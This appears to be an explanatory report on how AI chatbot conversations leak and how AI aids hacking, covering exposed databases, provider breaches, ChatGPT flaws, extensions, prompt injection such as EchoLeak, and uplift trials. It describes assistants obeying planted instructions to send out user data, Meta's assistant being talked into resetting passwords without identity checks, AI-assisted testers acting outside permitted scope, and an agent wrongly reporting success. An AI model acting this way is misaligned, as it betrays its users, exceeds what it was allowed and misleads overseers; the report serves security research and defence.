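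The best-known exposure involved DeepSeek, whose chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. That month the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that required no password and included users' chat histories, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. Wiz counted more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, and found secret keys among them. That figure doesn't show how many chats or users were involved, because a log entry is not the same as a conversation. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz suspected that others had also found the database because it was so easy to find, but had no evidence of this.

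An open database can expose much more data than it holds at one time. Vyro AI, which makes an image generator and two chatbots, had an open server that stored only two to seven days of logs. According to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*, search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices first listed the server in mid-February 2025, and researchers discovered it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every couple of days between those dates would have collected about two months of prompts. The logs also contained session tokens, which could have given a thief access to older chats.

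Bondu, which makes a talking AI toy, left more than 50,000 logs of children's chats on a website that anyone with a Gmail account could enter, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Bondu fixed the flaw after security researchers found it, and said it had no evidence that anyone else had accessed the site.

| Service | Chat data within reach | How long it was open | Found by | Known hostile access |
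|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai | Over 144,000 chat logs | Unclear; reported October 2026 | Cybernews | None |
| Chat & Ask AI | 300 million messages | Unclear; closed January 2026 | Harry | None |
| DeepSeek | Part of over 1 million log entries | Unclear; logs began on 6 January 2025 | Wiz | None |
| Vyro AI | 2–7 days of prompts at a time | Possibly two months or more | Cybernews | None |
| Bondu | Over 50,000 chat logs | Unclear; reported January 2026 | Security researchers | None |

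The last column shows how little outside researchers can learn. An attacker who copied one of these databases would have had no reason to announce it, and when a thief uses a stolen password, nothing shows whether it came from a chat or somewhere else.

Criminals also leave their own chats exposed. SOCRadar found seven open servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held stolen credentials and 8,257 AI messages, according to Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*.

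### Shared conversations in search engines

In 2025 many people published their chats without realising it. ChatGPT lets users create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has it. At the time, users could also tick a box in the sharing window to let search engines list the conversation.

On 30 July, Fast Company reported that Google searches turned up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health or relationships. The pages did not show the account holder's name, but people had sometimes included identifying details in their chats.

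OpenAI removed the box the next day. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The company also worked with search engines to remove the conversations already listed in their results. This could not delete copies people had saved, and one researcher collected nearly 100,000 of the chats.

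Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 20 August, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing Grok's share button created a web page that search engines could list, without the user ticking a box or seeing a warning. Forbes found medical questions, uploaded documents and at least one password in the conversations. xAI did not respond to Forbes's request for comment, and apparently did not announce a change like OpenAI's at the time.

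OpenAI could argue that its users had chosen to make their chats searchable, even if many had misunderstood the choice, but xAI could not. In both cases, people could read the chats without breaking into any system. The people known to have read them in bulk were journalists and researchers, and Forbes did not report that anyone had used the password.

ChatGPT users can find and delete old links under Settings, Data controls, Shared links. Grok's website has a similar list. Deleting the link itself is safer than deleting only the chat it came from. Google may keep showing an extract from a deleted page for a while, but it has a form for requesting an update. Deleting the link does not remove copies that other people have already saved.

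### Prompts taken from companies that run the models

Evidence of exploitation at inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own servers for other businesses, is much stronger. When someone uses an AI feature in an office program, the provider receives the full text of the request, though the user may not know the provider exists.

Fireworks AI, a provider with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders took billing information, datasets and credentials belonging to a limited number of customers.

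One of these customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. The intruders obtained transcripts of conversations between Notion's users and its AI assistant. Notion had been using Fireworks to sort the transcripts by subject, so its customers could see what their staff used AI for.

According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the intruders had accessed a small amount of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved. Notion wrote to the affected customers on 9 November, more than two weeks after the second break-in.

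Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts weren't labeled with their author or source. The missing labels make it harder to target a particular company, but they don't protect someone who mentioned their employer or pasted in a password. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords and API keys they had put into chats during that period. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), the company later reported that API keys for other services had been exposed.

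Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept the transcripts, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. Cornelißen also writes that Fireworks connected the second attack with a group that resells stolen access to language models. If so, the thieves may not have been looking for the chats. Notion has not reported that anyone used them.

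At Together AI, another inference provider, an intruder went further by downloading samples of customers' prompts and trying out secrets they contained, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The company had collected the samples to test its software, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that an AI coding agent at the company then put an access credential for the private store of samples into public code by mistake.

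The samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Such decoys can show that somebody has read a prompt. Dragos, which had investigated the attack on the Monterrey waterworks, used them on a large scale in Moore's (2026) study, *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, some of them keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody else had these keys, so if someone tried one, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

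*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, one of them since mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to create their own users. From 1 November they also used an AI-driven penetration testing tool.

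This proves that attackers stole prompts and searched them for ways into other systems. Dragos said the attackers "almost certainly" copied genuine requests too, since the providers were processing them alongside the decoys. That is a reasonable inference, but Dragos could track only its own prompts, so it could not show how many real customers lost data.

Dragos sells security products and did not name the three providers, but other companies' actions support its findings. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them after its own investigation. It also stopped listing 125 endpoints (access points for particular models) as suitable for customers who want no data stored. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of breaches. OpenRouter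 found no breach of its own systems.

Some of the stolen requests in the Dragos study carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, which tells a provider not to store a prompt after answering it. HD Moore, who led the research at Dragos, said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting cannot stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive.

Prompts have also been exposed without a break-in. One marketplace sends requests to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and Dragos found that resellers could save the text that passed through them. Some resellers tried to log in to Dragos's test servers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, they appeared to be individuals working from home internet connections. Better protection against intruders would not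 have helped, because the resellers had legitimate access to the text they misused.

A visit to a link in a prompt is weaker evidence of a leak than an attempt to use a key, because security software may open links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. Users had asked for no data retention on some of those requests. MiniMax turned the system off for the connections it had identified and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received anyone's prompts or answers. This looks like a privacy failure rather than an attack, but the only evidence for the explanation is MiniMax's own account.

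NEAR AI, which runs models and agents for customers, reported a break-in in which an intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved the chat histories of 18 agents on an older system (NEAR AI, 2026). On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including some in the company's confidential mode, but NEAR AI did not say that this had happened. The company found no sign that the intruder had accessed stored conversations from its discontinued Private Chat service.

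OpenRouter customers who write their own software can restrict requests to providers that promise not to store them. Opting out of training is not enough, because it doesn't exclude providers that keep data for other reasons. Dragos recommends avoiding reseller marketplaces and choosing providers directly. Leaving passwords and keys out of prompts is more reliable, because it protects them even if a provider breaks its promise or an intruder gets in.

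### Chats for sale and the search for passwords

Criminals have also tried to sell chats in bulk. In early 2025, someone on a criminal forum offered to sell data from OmniGPT, a service that gave users access to several companies' models. The seller claimed to have 34 million lines of conversation, the email addresses and phone numbers of 30,000 users, and links to files they had uploaded. Samples posted with the offer contained credentials and API keys.

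OmniGPT did not publicly confirm the theft, so the totals are the seller's claims. The 34 million lines of text are hard to compare with the 300 million messages in Chat & Ask AI's database, because a line may be only part of a message. But someone with criminal intent apparently had real OmniGPT chats, while no such person is known in the Chat & Ask AI case. It isn't known whether a buyer used the OmniGPT chats.

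The most thorough known search of stolen text for passwords took place in August 2025. It began with Drift, a chat product from the American firm Salesloft, though most of the stolen text was not chatbot conversations. Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to sales staff. Many also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift held access tokens for those records.

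Salesloft's investigation found that an intruder had been in its code storage between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Google reported that the intruder then used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. The intruder searched the copied records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the intruder's main purpose was to collect credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

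Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that was among the victims, said the intruder took customers' contact details and the text of support cases, in which customers write to staff about technical problems and sometimes paste in logs, passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and said it had seen no suspicious activity involving them.

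The theft and the search for credentials are well established, but Cloudflare's account does not show that the intruder used any of the keys stolen from the company. The case matters for chatbots because people put the same kinds of secrets into chats as into support requests, and an attacker can search both in the same way. It also shows that a chat product's connections to other systems can be worth more to a thief than anything people type into it.

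## Software flaws, browser extensions and manipulated assistants

Besides using stolen logins and open databases, attackers can reach someone's chats through a flaw in the chatbot's own software, a browser add-on that copies what is on the page, or an assistant that follows the wrong person's instructions. Researchers found serious flaws in ChatGPT in autumn 2026, but their tests used their own accounts. The browser add-ons, however, collected real users' chats, and the people who manipulated Meta's support assistant took over real Instagram accounts.

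### Flaws in ChatGPT

Between September and November 2026, researchers described four flaws that could have exposed ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had fixed all four by the time the details became public.

| Flaw | Found by | What it took | What an attacker could have reached | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden channel between accounts | Check Point | Victim used a prompt or shared chat supplied by the attacker | Chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail | By early September |
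| Lockdown Mode bypass | Check Point | Crafted content; no click needed in one version of the app | Chats and files | 18 September |
| Mac app | Objective-See | Malware already on the computer | Chat logs, browser sessions | 25 September |
| Shared link | Parameter | Victim opened a link while logged in | Private chats, actions on the account | 26 October |

The shared-link flaw was probably the most dangerous, because it needed no malware and very little from the victim. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a team at the security firm Parameter altered an ordinary shared ChatGPT conversation so that the attacker's code ran in the session of anyone who opened the link while logged in. The link led to the real ChatGPT website, so the usual advice to check a link's address would not have helped.

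In the team's tests, the code listed a user's recent conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. Goyal writes that the code could have done essentially anything the user could do on the site. That is plausible, but the tests he describes in detail only show the code stealing chats and don't show an owner losing control of an account.

The flaw came from the interaction of two features, one that draws graphs and one that previews small web pages inside a chat. ChatGPT runs previews in a closed-off frame because they can contain anyone's code, and the frame worked as intended. But the graph feature accepted messages from the preview without checking who had sent them. A company that tests its features one at a time could easily miss a flaw like this. The attack also took some work to develop, since its first version required the victim to connect an app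 that the researchers controlled.

The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that Parameter told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the attack, moved the flaw to its most serious category and finished the fix eight days later. Parameter did not report any use against real people. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000, probably less than criminals would have paid. Willison's *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) calls the payment "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

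OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own website, so users did not have to install anything. Opening a shared chat in a private browser window, without logging in, would have blocked the attack because the code would have had no session to use. Doing this would also protect against similar flaws in future.

The hidden channel between accounts, which Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research described on 8 September, required the victim to do more. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed workspace for one user's session. Containers from different accounts could not communicate directly, but they all fetched software from the same internal service. Check Point found that one container could leave text on that service for another to read.

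An attacker could therefore leave a task for someone else's ChatGPT. The victim had to use a prompt or shared conversation that pointed ChatGPT to the task. ChatGPT would then carry it out with the victim's permissions while answering the victim's question as usual. In Check Point's test, ChatGPT collected data from a connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session.

The victim would have had little chance of noticing the attack. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only sign was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the planted text. Employers would also have struggled to detect the attack. The security company Security Arsenal points out that the stolen data would have gone to OpenAI's own addresses, which most company networks allow, and that the attack put no malicious program on the victim's computer.

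The only known theft of email through this flaw took place in Check Point's own test, and Security Arsenal knew of no real-world abuse. Two headlines nevertheless suggest that criminals had used it: TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (2026) and Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of use.

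The internal service seems to have been involved in a real incident. Check Point said, according to medianet, that a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, originated in the same service. Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise. medianet does not link the Hugging Face case to the theft of any ChatGPT user's chats or email.

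The Mac flaw was the easiest to exploit, but only for an attacker whose malware was already on the computer. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies Mac security, told WIRED that the flaw was "insanely trivial" to exploit, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Have Let Malware Take Over the App* (2026). The ChatGPT app's components check that requests come from OpenAI's own software, and Wardle found a way for malware to pass those checks. The malware could then read the chat logs and make ChatGPT run commands, for example to get into the browser. WIRED reported no attacks on users.

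Malware on a Mac can do plenty of harm without this flaw, for example by copying session tokens as infostealers do. The flaw mattered because malware could make its requests appear to come from ChatGPT, which many users had presumably allowed to reach files and other programs. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* that Apple announced stricter controls on app permissions a week after OpenAI's fix. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

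The remaining flaw affected Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for ChatGPT users who are more worried about attacks. Specially prepared content in a web-page preview could get around the setting's restrictions and send out chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). 송 (2026) reports in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* that the attack could work without a click in the ChatGPT Classic app, and that OpenAI patched the flaw on 18 September. A month after that patch, Parameter reported its own way out of the preview feature, so fixing one flaw had not made it safe for ChatGPT to run strangers' code next to private chats.

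### Browser extensions that copied conversations

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking adverts. Many extensions need permission to read the pages a user visits, including chatbot conversations. An extension with this permission can copy both sides of a conversation without using a password or exploiting a flaw in the chatbot.

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promised to protect users' privacy online, was copying their conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension had about 6 million users on Google Chrome. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, which brought the total to more than 8 million users.

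The publisher had added the code in a July 2025 update. Browsers normally install such updates automatically, so people who already had the extension began sending out their chats without doing anything. The collection continued even when the user turned the VPN off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

Urban VPN's publisher disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected what people typed into AI services and shared it with an affiliated data company for marketing analysis. Unlike a thief using an infostealer, the publisher could therefore say it had told users. But people who install a privacy tool are unlikely to expect it to copy their conversations, and those who installed Urban VPN before July had agreed to different terms.

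Later that month, another security company, OX Security, described two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI product. Together they had more than 900,000 users. They requested permission to collect anonymous usage data, then copied full conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the addresses of open browser tabs, and sent them to the operators' server every 30 minutes.

Google had given Urban VPN Proxy and one of the two imitations a "Featured" badge, which is supposed to mark extensions that follow the company's recommended practices.

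The two reports cover nearly 9 million installations, but the number of people whose chats the extensions collected is unknown. Some users never opened a chatbot, and others may have had more than one of the extensions. Neither report showed that anyone had used the chats for blackmail or to break into a company. Even so, the extensions did more known harm to privacy than the four ChatGPT flaws, because their operators collected chats from the public for weeks or months.

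Users can check the browser's extensions menu to see which extensions they have installed. Removing an unneeded one is safer than relying on the store to withdraw it, since a withdrawn extension may stay on the computer. Removing an extension stops future collection but does not delete chats the operator already has.

### What encrypted traffic can reveal

Chatbot services encrypt the data sent between their servers and users, so someone watching the connection cannot read it. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that such an observer could sometimes still work out a conversation's topic, using a technique they called Whisper Leak.

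It relies on most chatbot services sending answers a few words at a time, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece of data or the time between pieces. These sizes and pauses form patterns that differ somewhat from one subject to another.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They mixed the traffic from these questions with traffic from more than 11,000 unrelated questions and trained programs to tell the two apart. They tested 28 language models, and for many of them the programs scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

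A high score of this kind can mislead when the target is rare. Suppose a program recognises 98% of conversations about money laundering and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, the program will raise about 200 false alarms for every correct alarm, which makes it nearly useless for surveillance.

The researchers therefore simulated an observer looking for one such conversation among 10,000. For many models, the simulated observer could set the program strictly enough that every alarm was correct and still catch between 5% and 50% of the target conversations. Catching 5% might be enough for a government that wants to identify some of the people asking about a banned subject. But the researchers had only about 11,700 unrelated questions, so it is less certain that the program would raise no false alarms on a service that handles millions of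 conversations.

An observer must also be able to record the traffic, as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network might. The observer has to choose a subject in advance and train a program to recognize it. Even when the program correctly flags a conversation, it reveals only the subject, not the wording or any password in it. Microsoft demonstrated this in an experiment and did not report seeing such an attack.

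OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of meaningless text to the pieces of each answer to disguise their size. Mistral made a similar change, and Microsoft said that xAI had also introduced protection. Microsoft tested its own change and concluded that it reduced the risk enough to make the attack impractical. Users of other services can lower the risk by avoiding sensitive subjects on public Wi-Fi or by using a VPN, though the Urban VPN case shows that the choice of VPN matters.

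### Hidden instructions and EchoLeak

An assistant that reads a user's email and documents also reads text that other people wrote. The language model receives the user's question and the retrieved material as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are the user's instructions. Prompt injection, which GTG-50020 used against a company that evaluates AI, exploits this weakness. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) refers to research from early 2023 which found that text in a tiny font on a web page could manipulate a chatbot.

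The best-known example that has been fixed is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the Israeli company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and internal chats. Aim found that an outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential material, follow the instructions and pass some of the material to the outsider.

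Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email. The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not a password or access to the organisation's network. Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's existing filters, which were meant to catch planted instructions and stop data from leaving.

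Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything, and said no customers had been affected. The fix took about five months, according to Aim, compared with eight days for the shared-link flaw in ChatGPT. This may be partly because Parameter's attack depended on a specific programming error, whereas EchoLeak depended on Copilot working roughly as designed, reading incoming mail and using it in answers.

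A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT the same year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that the security company Radware found it in Deep Research, an agent OpenAI introduced in February 2025, and that OpenAI fixed it. Fox News' *AI flaw leaked Gmail data before OpenAI patch* advised readers not to let AI tools analyse emails or documents from unknown senders, since hidden text could trigger actions they would not see. Following this advice would reduce the risk, but it is hard to do with an email assistant, because people use one largely to deal with messages from strangers.

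The hidden channel that Check Point found a year later also relied on ChatGPT obeying planted text. Retiring the internal service closed that channel but did not make the model better at recognising whose instructions to follow. Check Point warned that other AI assistants might have similar weaknesses.

### Instagram accounts taken through a support assistant

The EchoLeak flaw in Copilot could expose confidential material. Meta had let its AI support assistant change people's accounts, and in the first week of June 2026 attackers used it to take over several high-profile Instagram accounts. According to Madgula, they manipulated the assistant into bypassing identity checks and resetting passwords, which locked the owners out.

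Madgula describes the exact method only as alleged, and "a number of" accounts could mean a handful or many more. The attackers apparently talked to the assistant directly, as any customer could, and did not need to hide instructions in an email or web page. The assistant let the person it was talking to change an account without proof that they owned it. Better protection against planted text would not have helped, because the instructions came directly from that person.

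Human support staff make the same mistake, and criminals have long phoned help desks pretending to be customers who have lost access. But an assistant is likely to respond in much the same way to everyone, while different staff make different mistakes. Attackers who find a request that works on an assistant can repeat it against other accounts until the company notices.

### Assistants that leak and assistants that act

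Someone who obtains a leaked conversation usually has to take another step to profit from it, such as trying a password found there. An assistant that can take actions can do the damage itself. In the Instagram attacks, the assistant helped the attackers set a new password, so they did not have to search anyone's messages for one.

The two problems also need different defences. To prevent leaks, a company can limit what the assistant reads and where it can send data. To prevent unauthorised actions, the most reliable check is outside the language model. For example, the account system could refuse to reset a password until the owner confirms the change through a phone number or email address already on file. That rule would apply even if an attacker persuaded the assistant to make an exception.

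Many assistants can now leak private data and take actions for their users. ChatGPT can hold years of conversations and open a user's mailbox, and the Mac app could run commands on the computer. Wardle compared AI agents to a building manager who "has access to the keys to all the rooms". Check Point calls an assistant a "coerced insider" when an outsider manipulates it into misusing access that its user gave it for good reasons.

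Check Point sells security products, so it benefits from such warnings, but its advice is sensible. It recommends that companies find out which AI tools their staff use and what those tools connect to, and that they monitor what an assistant does as well as what it writes. In the Gmail test, a company that checked only the assistant's answers would have seen a normal reply to the user's question.

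Users can disconnect services they no longer need. If someone disconnects Gmail from ChatGPT after finishing a task, attackers cannot use planted instructions to reach the mailbox through that connection, although they may still reach anything already copied into the chat. The user will have to reconnect Gmail the next time they need it.

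## Experiments comparing people with and without AI

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which people are randomly assigned to do a set of hacking tasks with or without AI, so the groups should otherwise be similar. The published results seem to conflict. In a trial that ended in January 2026, AI made so little difference that chance could explain most of it. In another experiment later that year, people with AI scored on average more than twice as high as people without it.

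### Non-experts with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. The tasks involved working through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

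Half of the participants had access to AI and half did not. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with access used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI. For technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, the gain was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

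A test that nearly everyone fails shows little about how much AI helped, because someone who got much further with AI still counts as a failure. The failures do show that a 2025 chatbot was not enough to get these people through a difficult attack in eight hours. RAND recommends that future studies focus on the tasks where attackers get stuck, since a modest improvement there could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

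RAND also found that novices gained most on the first few questions in each chain. It calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but did not help equally with every task. If criminals respond in the same way, AI may increase the number of people who try hacking more than it improves their chances of success.

The statistically insignificant gains in speed (2.2 times for novices, 1.4 times for technical participants) were also measured only among people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the group with AI would include more slow finishers, and the true gain for novices could be larger than 2.2 times.

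Refusals slowed people down. Half of the AI users met a refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all AI users, had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is the right way to test a public chatbot but not a less restrictive model.

### Why an 18-point gain can be insignificant

A gain of 18 points sounds large, and an example with round numbers shows why it may still be due to chance. Suppose 80 novices take part in a trial, 40 with AI and 40 without, and about half of them finish. (RAND's 157 participants would form four groups of roughly this size if they divided evenly by skill as well as by access to AI.)

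Even if AI had no effect, the two groups would rarely have exactly the same number of finishers, just as two people who each toss a coin 40 times will seldom get the same number of heads. The standard error measures how much the difference typically varies by chance:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.112, or about 11 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 22 points. The measured gain was 18 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. That range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, about one trial in ten would still produce a gap of 18 points or more in either direction. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty.

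"Insignificant" therefore means that the trial was too small to tell whether AI had an effect. A trial would need about 120 novices in each group, or 240 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points.

The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but the 13-point difference depends on four uncertain completion rates instead of two. With 40 people in each group, its margin of error would be about 31 points. RAND accordingly calls its evidence on this limited.

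Counting the steps each person completes gives more information than recording only whether they finish. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on programs written by others.) Some had code written by AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% range 0.16 to 1.71), a statistically significant difference.

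However, when Che and colleagues compared the groups task by task, the result was not significant. In that analysis, a participant with the AI-written code had a 59% chance (range 46% to 72%) of outdoing one without it, and 50% would mean no effect. A small gain for novices seems likely, but the evidence for it depends on the method of analysis.

Weaker participants also appeared to benefit most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of this improvement may be unrelated to AI, because people who do unusually badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better the next time.

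### The same challenges with an AI agent

After the trial, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, June 2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

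The retest is strong evidence that AI had become more capable, because it used the same challenges that almost everyone in the trial had failed. But no novices took part and there was no comparison group, so the retest does not measure uplift.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and note that a chatbot can help with the installation. This is plausible, since the amateur who breached 14 companies used the same tool and gave it little technical direction. But the researchers who ran the retest knew the challenges and could presumably tell when a program had hung. A novice might give up during installation, or believe the agent when it wrongly reported success. Only a trial with novices would show how many of them could solve the challenges.

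The retest also replaced older models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so not every run was a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may similarly leave the next attacker's agent an easy way in.

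Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts on this task. With AI, the novices understood the programs at twice the rate, which brought them up to the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing.

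The participants used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by default, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of 48 studies. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) then gave the same two programs to nine AI models, most of them much newer than GPT-4o, which worked as agents without human help. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on both programs, meaning that the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point out of seven. The other six models were less consistent.

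This study was not a trial with people either, and both programs were small. Doria and colleagues found that the successful agents worked by reading large amounts of code and seldom going back to it. This approach may not work on bigger programs. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, between 2% and 39%, depending on the type, were too big to fit into even one of the largest working memories available in a model.

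### Experienced testers with an agent

The clearest gain for people using AI comes from an experiment that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described in November in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people with practical experience of penetration testing, paired them by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Each group of 20 included 13 people with at least a sustained record of independent testing and only one near beginner level.

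Each participant spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network. They knew only the starting address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. The AI users had Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the others could not use any language model. Experts checked the participants' reports and scored each confirmed finding from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8 points, for complete control of a system.

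| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Confirmed findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| People who acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The AI user had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 18 or more would favor the same side only about once in 2,500 experiments. The result was clear with a quarter as many people as in RAND's trial because the difference was much larger. Pairing people by experience also removed some of the variation between the groups.

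Even so, someone without AI got the highest score. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them serious. Two people in that group got into the internal network through a gateway that none of the AI users managed to exploit. Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 went through the same web application. People who use the same model may therefore tend to attack in the same way and miss the same things.

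Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person. It scored 76, better than the average AI user, but never reached the internal network because it kept working on a web application that led nowhere. People helped mainly by deciding when to persist and when to try something else. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant asked it to keep looking and reached the internal network. Another stopped after a similar report. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that experienced people still added something the agent lacked.

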